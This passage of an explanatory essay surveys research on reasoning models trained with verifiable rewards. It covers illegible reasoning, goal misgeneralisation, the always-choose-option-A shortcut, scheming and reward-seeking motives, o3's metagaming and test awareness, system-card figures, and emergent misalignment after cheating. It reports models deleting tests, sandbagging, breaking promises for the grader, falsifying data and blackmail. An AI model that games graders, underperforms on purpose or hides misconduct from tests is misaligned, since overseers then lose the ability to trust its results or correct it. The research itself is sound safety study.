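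| Safety training: later training on the reasoning distorts it | Versions saved before that training lack the oddities |

Jose's own view, given in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, combines some of these. The odd words may play no part in the reasoning, but the model may do useful computation while it writes them. Jose expected removing them to lower accuracy, "though not much". That fits poorly with a fall of 53 per cent, unless removing them did other damage.

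1a3orn discusses a related possibility, that filler breaks up a repetitive line of thought, as a walk might for a person. If so, odd text should come in long blocks, and there should be fewer of them in models that can interrupt themselves by using tools. 1a3orn doubts that models write strangely to hide their thoughts from people. In o3's reasoning, "marinade" was about 8,300 times as common as in ordinary text when the model worked on science questions, but only about 6,900 times as common in tests of its conduct, where it had more reason to hide something.

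The evidence on whether departures from plain language help the model is mixed. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and the model's performance fell slightly. This is only weak evidence against pure drift, because any additional reward pulls training away from accuracy to some extent. Developers at Meta, quoted in the same discussion, report that gibberish usually lowers reward and becomes rarer early in training, but can increase later when some completions that contain it succeed. Gibberish could spread this way whether it was useful or only a by-product.

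Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, make the most detailed case for drift. They prove that RLVR places no limit on how far a model can move from human language, whereas imitation of a fixed set of texts does. They also prove that limiting this movement limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so these proofs do not show that the best reasoning must be unreadable. If people get a question wrong 10 per cent of the time, a model that never gets it wrong is infinitely far from human language by this measure, even if it reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers alone can produce the whole effect, but they still call it language drift because the same reasoning would then lead to a different answer.

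Their experiments are more informative. They trained three small models on school mathematics, five times each, by RLVR and by imitation. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they had other models guess the final answer from part of it. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve few of the problems before training, reasoning learned through RLVR was harder to follow than reasoning learned by imitation. For Qwen, which could already solve most of them, there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate RLVR runs were also worse at guessing answers from one another's reasoning than models trained by imitation were, as we would expect from drift. But the imitation models had all learned from the same worked solutions, so they should do well on this test whether or not RLVR causes drift.

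Some of R1's gibberish may come from how a provider runs the model rather than from its training. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment with R1 running on a different company's servers, and found much less illegible text and much higher accuracy. Jose had answered earlier doubts by saying that other providers also consistently produced illegible text, and that less random sampling reduces it. For o3, transcripts from before safety training apparently contain words with shifted meanings but few of the long repetitions found in the released model, so safety training may explain the repetitions but not the shifted meanings.

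### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on Biddulph's essay expected useless text to mostly disappear if developers penalized long reasoning. Biddulph agreed that this would probably work but advised against it, because it might teach models to compress information in ways that people can't decode. In the loan task, the penalty would probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. Biddulph would rather keep the useless text, since it may still show how the model used to reason, much as biologists learn about extinct animals from fossils.

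According to this reply, useless text survives only while the penalty for it is small, but sometimes it disappears even without a penalty. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on futoshiki, a number puzzle, its reasoning shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, although the reward depended only on the answer. Biddulph's claim that nothing removes useless text is therefore too strong.

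Developers could also test which text is unnecessary by gradually raising a length penalty. If text disappears without any loss of accuracy, it was unnecessary. They would also have to check whether an outside reader can still follow what remains, in case the model has compressed its reasoning instead of dropping the useless part.

### Vestiges, by-products and adaptations

The best candidates for vestiges are the puzzles on which CIR began well above zero and fell close to it, if the model also did as well answering directly as it did after reasoning. Even for these puzzles, CIR shows only that the answer once depended on the reasoning text, not that the text made the answer more accurate. To establish a vestige, researchers would have to compare accuracy with and without reasoning at several points in training and find that reasoning helped at first but that the benefit later disappeared.

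Biddulph's clearest example is a coding model at OpenAI that could earn its reward by deleting the tests. When the developers penalised any mention of this plan, the model wrote long attempts at an honest solution and then deleted the tests anyway. Such attempts had once helped it solve problems, so they may be vestiges. But the penalty applied to the reasoning itself, so the text was now under selection.

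Reasoning that had a CIR near zero from the start probably never helped. But on those puzzles, the instructions called for reasoning and the model could already write it, so the reasoning may be inherited rather than a by-product of selection for right answers. The case for a by-product is stronger where useless text becomes more common during training, as gibberish did at Meta. Researchers would still need to remove the gibberish to confirm that it does nothing, and compare the results with runs that used random rewards to rule out chance.

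The reasoning on hard MATH problems is very likely an adaptation, because the answers came to depend on it as accuracy rose. The reasoning on the puzzles where it added 18 points is very likely an adaptation too. The loan model's text is partly an adaptation, because its favourable or unfavourable tone carries the decision to the recommendation, and training could select for that. The remarks about retirement and small deficits only need to supply the tone, and other remarks might have done so equally well.

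## Motives that the reward cannot tell apart

Rewards can fail to determine a model's motives, just as they failed to determine the loan model's choice of remarks. A model that answers every training problem correctly may be trying to solve the problems or to produce whatever the grader will accept. As long as the answer key is right, both motives lead to the same answers and earn the same reward. They would lead to different answers only if the key contained a mistake and the model noticed it.

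Biology has a version of this problem. If two traits always occur together, the success of the organisms that have them doesn't show which trait selection favoured.

### Hearts that pump and thump

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini go further. They argue that natural selection *cannot* favour one such trait over the other. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, and animals that do one do the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, breaks their argument into four premises:

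1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, some claim about what would have happened must be true, such as that pumping would still have spread if the two had come apart.
2. Such a claim can be true only if selection has a mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the animal and its surroundings.

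Sober accepts the claims about counterfactuals and mindlessness but not the other two. The pull of gravity on the Earth also depends on its surroundings, including the sun and moon, yet there are laws of gravity. Sober's example of a law about selection comes from Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios. In a population that mates at random, where sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that a law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a law of evolution would have to account separately for every kind of creature and environment. That may rule out one law for all traits, but Fisher's model can be true of sex ratios without applying to other traits.

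Sober's objection to the second premise is more damaging. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini allow that mud caused Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo, even if there are no laws about mud and battles. If that claim doesn't need a law, it is hard to see why "pumping caused these animals to survive" should need one.

Sober answers that there was selection for pumping if pumping made animals leave more offspring, as his toy illustrates. The blog post *selection against* (2010) quotes a review of the book in which the philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher give the same answer. Experiments can often separate the causes. For example, geneticists can disable one of two correlated genes, then the other, then both.

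Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that they never denied any of this. Scientists can run experiments, they say, but natural selection can't, and it depends only on the correlation between traits and success, which is the same for both traits. But selection for a trait doesn't require anything to identify that trait as the cause of success. The holes in Sober's toy let small balls through, although nothing in the toy identifies size as the cause. According to Sober (2008), Fodor had earlier conceded this point about a similar toy, which selected marbles for being round and not for being red, although the same marbles were both.

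They also object that if "selected for" *means* "causes success", then causing success can't explain why a trait was selected for. That is correct, but biologists want to explain why the trait became common, and its contribution to success explains that.

### Traits that never came apart

Some traits can't be separated. In Block and Kitcher's example, a dark moth is also a dark moth smaller than Manhattan, and probably nobody could ever build a moth larger than that. It hardly matters which of these properties selection favoured, because no moth will ever have one without the other.

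The distinction between two things matters more when they could occur separately but didn't during selection. A frog snaps at small dark objects that move. In its pond these are mostly flies, so the habit feeds it. Sober's account correctly implies that selection favoured the habit because it catches flies. But the frog will also snap at a moving pellet. A frog that recognised flies and ignored everything else might have eaten just as well in the same pond.

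Pumping and thumping belong to the same heart, and only pumping helps, but a fly detector and a dark-speck detector are alternative mechanisms, either of which would feed the frog. If they take the same resources to build and lead to the same meals, selection favours neither, and the outcome depends on which arose first or most easily. Much the same was true of the Bahamian snails that evolved similar shells by different routes of growth. So the replies to Fodor succeed, but we can't use them to work out which of two equally successful mechanisms an animal has.

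Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think artificial selection is easier to interpret than natural selection, because we can ask the breeder which trait was the target. This doesn't carry over to RLVR, where the designers can tell us what they wanted but training responds only to the scores.

### The coin and option A

In the standard example from machine learning, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on game levels in which a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent, but it pursues something that coincided with the intended goal only in training.

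In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. In one condition, the right answer was always option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A. They then tested the models on questions with shuffled options.

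Llama 3.1-8B answered 82 per cent of the test questions correctly after ordinary training with shuffled options. After training in which option A was always right, it scored 31 per cent and chose A 94 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell from about 67 to 26 per cent, and it chose A almost every time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

Solving the problems earns as much reward as always choosing A only if the model never makes a mistake, although Mishra and colleagues describe the two strategies as earning identical reward. A model that solves 67 per cent of the problems earns a reward 67 per cent of the time by solving them and every time by choosing A. The reward therefore selects for choosing A. The first stage of training increased this advantage, because it allowed the model to give only a letter, with no written working. The shortcut offered less extra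 reward to the larger Qwen models, which may be why they resisted it. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model was also fairly good at the problems.

Some models kept doing the mathematics. In one response, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A language model used as a judge found this mismatch between sound reasoning and a wrong choice in 66 per cent of that model's test responses. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found it in 19 per cent. Once the model always chooses A, the reward gives it no incentive either to drop the arithmetic or to use it.

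The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 27 per cent after ordinary training. The researchers also asked it whether it would rather earn money by killing people or through honest work. It chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model had become violent. Although this was a single prompt, swapping the options shows that the model's choice depended on position.

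### Red crosses and red diamonds

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what determines which goal an agent learns when several goals earn the same reward. They trained small networks to find an object in a maze. If the object is always a red cross, an agent that seeks red things does as well as one that seeks crosses. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 more on two objects in succession, then tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs from a set of 24.

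The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Agents also kept earlier goals, so one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature developed less. An agent that had learned to seek red diamonds could already find red crosses by their colour, so it learned little about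 their shape.

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a target *V*. If *φ* marks the features of the goal and *v_g* is the goal's current value, the features change by

$$\Delta v=(V-v_g)\,\frac{K\varphi}{\varphi^{\mathsf T}K\varphi}$$

The matrix *K* records how readily the network learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. It plays a role like that of *G* in the breeder's equation, including for correlated responses. Here are the values that result from the researchers' estimates of *K*, if all features start at zero and *V* is 1:

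| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the bottom row, the earlier training reduces the value of crosses to well under half of what it would have been, but reduces the value of diamonds only slightly.

The model agrees with these agents partly because it was fitted to them. But a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance. On the full data, which include further agents trained with distracting objects in the maze, the model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred 87.7 per cent of the time. Leaving out the order of the two stages reduced this only to 87.1 per cent, while leaving out the earlier stage reduced it to 77.3 per cent.

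The experiment used toy mazes, one kind of network, and one run per agent. Networks designed for images are known to be biased towards shape, and nobody knows what the equivalent biases of a language model are. Still, the experiment shows that the goal an agent learns can be predictable even when several goals would earn the same reward. Here, the network's biases and earlier training mostly determined which of those goals the agent learned.

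### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen proposed a way of reasoning about the motives of much more capable systems, called the *behavioural selection model*. Its argument has three steps:

1. Training gives more influence to those computations inside a model that cause rewarded behaviour. Mallen calls such computations "cognitive patterns".
2. Several different motives cause behaviour that earns the same, maximal reward.
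3. What decides between them is therefore how likely each motive was to begin with. If training stops early, even a motive that earns less reward may survive.

In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. Mallen describes three kinds that could earn maximal reward. A *reward-seeker* aims at reward itself. A *schemer* has a goal it can achieve only after training, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact. A *patchwork* consists of many local habits, such as making the tests pass in coding tasks and flattering the judge in essays, which together earn as much reward as a single general motive would.

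The claim that rewarded behaviour strengthens its causes fits an older view, associated with the researcher Alex Turner, that reward shapes a model's habits and is not itself the model's goal. Suppose a robot has a circuit that makes it grab any rubbish it sees. Rewarding the robot for tidying strengthens the circuit, though nothing in the circuit represents reward. This view describes the update well and refutes the idea that a trained system must want reward, but it doesn't rule out that one could. Language models are trained on text about graders and training, so reasoning about what the grader rewards may be among the patterns that get strengthened, and experiments are needed to find out whether it is.

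However, the claim is too simple as a general rule. Python code became more common in one language model when the rewards were random. The maze agents also show that a pattern's growth depends on what the network has already learned. The agent that already sought red would have earned full reward by seeking crosses, but its cross-seeking grew only weakly because there was little left to gain. Mallen acknowledges such effects of history and accepts that the model predicts poorly where they are strong.

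These motives earn only roughly equal reward. A patchwork of habits fails on new kinds of task that none of the habits covers. A schemer may give up reward to pursue its real goal, or mistake a test for a genuine opportunity and get caught. Developers also select among models by testing them before release. They can offer high reward for doing something harmful, which a reward-seeker would accept and a careful schemer would refuse. Such tests could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

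Small differences in reward matter if training lasts long enough. As a rough illustration, suppose motives compete like types in a population, and one starts with a thousandth of its rival's influence. If its influence relative to the rival's grows by 1 per cent per update, it catches up after about 690 updates. At 0.1 per cent, it needs about 6,900. If both motives lead to exactly the same reward, it never catches up.

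### Which motives are likely to begin with?

One argument about the starting point relies on counting. Countless long-term goals would give a system a reason to earn reward during training, but there is only one goal of following instructions, so systems with such long-term goals (schemers) might be likely as a group even if each particular goal is improbable. Critics answer that the same reasoning would imply that learning is impossible, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Yet trained networks often succeed on new examples. Counting works only if the possibilities are about equally likely, and networks are much more likely to learn some than others.

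The counts are also arbitrary, because the number of motives depends on how finely one divides them, just as the number of an animal's traits does. Mallen's definition is broad enough to include a motive to put a closing bracket after an opening one, and any behaviour is consistent with a motive to produce exactly that behaviour.

Another argument is that training favours simple goals. A single general aim might take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of local habits, which would favour reward-seekers and schemers over patchworks. But a system with a general aim still needs to know how to pass tests and write essays, so the saving may be small. Speed favours habits, because a system acting from habit doesn't have to work out how an action serves a distant goal. And how easily we can describe a goal is a poor guide to how easily a network learns it. "Black" is as simple a description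 as "red", but the maze agents learned much less about black, probably because the walls were black too.

Pretraining is probably the most important influence on the starting point for current language models. Mallen points out that these models stop far short of maximal reward. Many finish training without discovering ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. Qwen3-8B failed to learn the film quotation from rewards alone for the same reason. Knowing which motives earn the *most* reward therefore helps little in predicting the motives of current models. It may help more with future models if developers train them much harder.

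### Adaptations with unwelcome descriptions

Some unintended motives are adaptations rather than by-products. In the training levels, running to the end led the agent to the coin, and training reinforced it for that reason. The habit was therefore an adaptation to those levels, even though the designers wanted the agent to learn something else. Running past a coin that lies elsewhere is a by-product of that habit. Choosing option A is an even clearer adaptation, because it earned more reward than solving the problems did.

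A schemer's efforts to earn reward would be an adaptation, and so would having some long-term goal, if the goal produced those efforts. But a schemer that wanted paperclips would earn no more reward than one that wanted staples, so training wouldn't select *for* wanting paperclips. That preference would have to come from pretraining, from chance, or from a connection with something else that training favoured. If the system would have worked just as hard for reward without any long-term goal, then having one contributed nothing to the reward it earned.

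Designers can sometimes make the reward distinguish between motives by changing the training problems. If the coin appears in different places, running to the end is no longer enough to get the reward. This works only for alternative motives the designers have thought of, and less well if they change the problems late. Mishra and colleagues gave the models that had learned to choose A another 200 updates with the options shuffled. Several models largely recovered on mathematics, but in two of the three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general-knowledge questions.

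## Reasoning about the grader

A model that aims at whatever the grader will accept has a reason to think about the grader. Researchers first looked for such thoughts in what models write. More recently, they have changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changes too.

### What o3 wrote during training

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of the reasoning model o3 in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's research blog. These versions were saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training.

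In tabletop games, players who *metagame* use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's story. In one of their tests, the model has to log readings that exceed a limit and comes under pressure to falsify them. If the model considers whether an inspector will notice, it is reasoning within the story, but if it considers which keywords the test's scoring checks for, as o3 did, it is metagaming.

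The tests of conduct put the model in invented situations like this one, where it could lie, cheat or underperform. Over this stretch of training, the share of o3's responses that included a remark that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, so the model was not making the remark indiscriminately. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by another language model, rose on both kinds of test.

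In the test with the falsified readings, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model was not mentioning graders more often just because it wrote more. o3 had apparently become readier to think about being tested, but it did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it to classify transcripts.

Another comparison used a quiz that tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. In the standard version, the model learns that scoring *above* some threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a possible reason to fail. In the counterfactual version, scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment, so a model aiming to be deployed would try to do well, just like one that simply answers the questions. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the standard version.

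Both versions mention an evaluation, a threshold and deployment, so the increase can't come from a growing tendency to discuss evaluations whenever a prompt mentions one. It must be related to the direction of the incentive. But the standard version is also stranger, because tests normally reward good answers, and the increase may just reflect attempts to interpret the odd instruction.

The model did not behave better as it reasoned more about oversight. In a test of whether it hides power-seeking survey answers from a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall. In many other tests, the rate rose or stayed high, though the researchers found no sign of emergent misalignment.

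### Changing what a model believes

Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what influences a model, as the loan officer that never cited nationality showed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore tests the grader's influence experimentally. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers both pursuing reward for its own sake and pursuing it as a means to something else, which are different motives in the behavioural selection model.

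To change a model's beliefs, they used *synthetic document finetuning*. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals written as though a claim were true, and trained the model to predict their text. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to Python programs that build lists with list comprehensions, a compact syntax, instead of loops that add one item at a time. The documents describe how the grader scores programs but never show a model acting on that information, because the trained model might then simply imitate the example.

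If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them and be trying to please users. An early version of the experiment had a similar problem. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law favours list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and complied with it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, adds another possible explanation, that the documents might merely make the model think of list comprehensions.

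The remedy is to give a second authority the opposite preference. One copy of the model reads that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f* while the other authority *D* prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. A second copy reads the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's programs show the feature, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that follows the other authority instead has a negative gap. Both copies read about both features equally often, so exposure to a feature can't by itself produce a gap.

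Højmark and colleagues also tried the much easier method of stating the two preferences in the prompt. This detected reward-seeking in early and late versions of o3, but no consistent increase between them. They suspect that models recognise a stated conflict as a test. In one response, for example, the model took the grader's preference to be a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership.

### The trend in o3

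The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during the same ability training. They used three coding style choices that don't affect whether a program works, and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Covering every pair of authorities in both directions for each style choice took 36 altered copies of each version.

The gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest version of the model to the latest. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authorities in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tests, and the gap between grader and users probably shrank on coding tasks that involved an ethical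 dilemma. These results come from a single training run.

Later versions also mentioned the invented preferences more often in their reasoning, so the gap might have grown because they recalled the documents better. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, and the average gap still grew. But this left at most 1.1 per cent of the earliest version's responses on each of ten tests, so the check is weaker than its high statistical confidence suggests.

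In their reasoning, models thought about the grader's preference fairly often and almost never about those of the other authorities. A model that recalls only the grader's preference isn't choosing the grader over the user, and may even assume that the user agrees. Thinking of the grader first is arguably part of reward-seeking, but it is less worrying than knowing what users want and doing something else.

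Some responses in the honesty experiment did show an open conflict. In this experiment, the model can complete a coding task only by using a tool it promised a supervisor not to use. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other read the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty (%) |
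|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The gap rose from 16 points to 78. Højmark and colleagues usually convert rates to log-odds, because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. In terms of odds, the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

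The late version's 87 per cent was close to its rate before it read any documents, as we would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In the condition where the rate was 9 per cent, the leadership wanted the task finished, but the model usually kept its promise anyway, so whether reward-seeking made this model honest depended on the grader.

### Checking the method on known cases

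The measure is useful only if it is accurate for models whose dispositions researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each copy sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to please. On the three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model leaned further that way, so training had still moved the copy towards users. A change in the gap is therefore easier to interpret than its absolute size.

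They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained using RLVR on programming problems with exploitable tests. Both had learned to pass by altering the tests. On list comprehensions, training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5.

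The invented documents never mention the cheating these models had learned, so a narrow habit of altering tests wouldn't explain the change in coding style. But the comparison is with the original models, not with models trained for equally long on sound tests, so it can't show how much of the increase came from learning to cheat and how much from RLVR itself.

### What system cards report

Developers now describe awareness of graders and tests in *system cards*, the reports they publish about a new model's risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives figures from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of responses at high reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at high effort. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000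 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Despite this large apparent improvement, Apollo declined to treat low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model so often recognised the tests. The measured rates of test awareness may also be too low, since GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card distinguishes metagaming from *oversight gaming*, in which the model acts on its metagaming in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

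Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model doesn't express. Its June card for Claude Fable 5, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues, describes internal signals that distinguish environments where cheating is easy from those where it is hard. Both this distinction and unspoken reasoning about graders grew stronger during training. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card reported hidden awareness of grading in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and 6 per cent of episodes were actively exploitative. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging, but not the code.

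For Claude Opus 4.8, whose card appeared in May, the corresponding figure was about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some with no mention of grading in the prompt. The Fable figure covers only the riskier coding environments, so the lower figure for Opus does not necessarily mean that it is less aware. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on unspoken awareness of graders. It describes a case where the model obtained the correct answers without permission and then tried to avoid suspicion.

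### Adaptation or by-product?

Andersson changed the length of widowbirds' tails and counted nests to measure mating success. Højmark and colleagues instead changed a model's belief about its grader and counted features of the programs it wrote. This experiment can therefore show that a model is sensitive to its grader, but not whether this sensitivity earned reward during training.

Reasoning about the grader plausibly helped models earn reward. Suppose a problem asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and hidden tests include an empty list and names with accents. A model that reasons about what the tests probably cover will handle these cases and pass more often. This should help most on hard tasks with unclear requirements, and developers train reasoning models on many such tasks. Successful cheating is a less likely source of the benefit in o3, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya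 report that its observed rate stayed very low throughout this stretch of training.

The argument for a by-product starts from cases where reasoning about graders earns no reward. The alignment tests were not part of o3's training, and ordinary unit tests give the same result whether a program uses single or double quotation marks. But a behavior can be an adaptation even if it is useless in some cases. A frog gains nothing by snapping at a pellet, though its snapping is an adaptation for catching flies. To call o3's reasoning about graders a by-product of training, one has to show that it didn't help during training. It might have been a side effect of a habit of considering every possible meaning of an unclear instruction. A model pretrained on text about exams and benchmarks would then mention graders among the possibilities, whether or not this improved its answers.

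The two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment on training problems | If it is an adaptation | If it is a by-product of careful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the model's representation of the grader | Reward falls | Reward hardly changes |
| Compare equally careful attempts at one problem | Those that consider the grader succeed more often | They succeed equally often |
| Train on vague or on fully specified problems | Sensitivity grows mainly with the vague ones | It grows with both if both reward careful reasoning |

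Anthropic has done something close to the first experiment. When its researchers pushed Fable 5's internal activity away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is the best evidence for adaptation. It would be stronger if an equally large push in an unrelated direction lowered the reward less, because any disturbance might make a model worse at the task. The same representation may also carry information about what the task requires, which would help a model even if it weren't aiming for a high grade.

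The evidence from o3 is less direct. The sandbagging quiz shows that its reasoning about evaluation responds to incentives, which fits an adaptation for working out what earns reward. It fits the by-product explanation almost as well, since a model that reasons carefully would also spend more time on the stranger version of the quiz. Longer reasoning is a poor explanation, at least in the test where length stayed constant. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also note that a model can recognise an alignment test and still guess wrongly what it rewards. If training had refined this skill, the model should guess better than that on familiar problems, but the alignment tests were unfamiliar.

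Neither o3 study included a run with random rewards, so chance and the update rule may also have contributed. In a direct experiment, researchers would train copies of one model on the same programming problems, stating every requirement to some copies and leaving the others to guess a few. They could then measure the grader gap in each copy.

For now, adaptation seems the better explanation of grader-tracking in coding, mainly because of the result from Fable 5. If so, the willingness of a late version of o3 to break a promise for the grader is a by-product of a habit that helped it write programs that passed.

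### After safety training

Later training changed o3's metagaming unevenly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that between the end of ability training and the released model, it fell slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent, in a test with an impossible coding task. In the sandbagging quiz it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

In the test with the falsified readings, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to report the readings honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned that such tests reward honesty and stopped writing about it. The researchers were still working on how to tell these explanations apart. They had also seen reasoning about the reward process increase when models received more ability training after safety training, though they had not studied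 this in depth.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's recent internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

The belief experiment doesn't depend on what a model writes, but the published o3 results cover only versions from before safety training. The obvious next step would be to repeat it on the released model. A large gap would show that the sensitivity survived safety training, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because the invented documents might have failed to change what the model believed.

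## Broad changes in conduct after narrow training

A late version of o3 broke a promise in a coding task when it believed that the grader would reward this. Some training also changes behavior in situations with no code and no obvious grader. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Later that year, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning. Its models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users and undermine oversight.

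This may be a correlated response, like the white patches that may have come with tameness in the farm foxes. Training rewards cheating but not blackmail or lying to users. If those also become more common, they may be connected to cheating, but chance or reinforcement learning in general could also be the cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare several models trained to cheat with several trained in the same way but without the opportunity to cheat.

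### Cheating and the conduct that came with it

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran an experiment of this kind with openly available tools. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong expected answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising each test's input and returning the answer it expected. The instructions described both tricks. The team ran this training five times, and again in a patched environment where neither trick worked.

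Three tests then measured the models' conduct. In the first, an automated auditor led each model through 101 invented scenarios, and a judge scored the transcripts for eight kinds of misconduct. In the second, the model learns that its company is about to install a system that detects misaligned AI, and it has material it could use for blackmail to prevent the installation. In the third, the model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if the firm finds one more human manager breaking the rules, and it could invent a violation. The overall score is the average of ten scores, eight from the first test and one from each of the others, and a higher score means worse conduct.

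By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem. Their other misconduct rose at about the time the cheating began, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. This timing is good evidence that the cheating and the other misconduct are connected.

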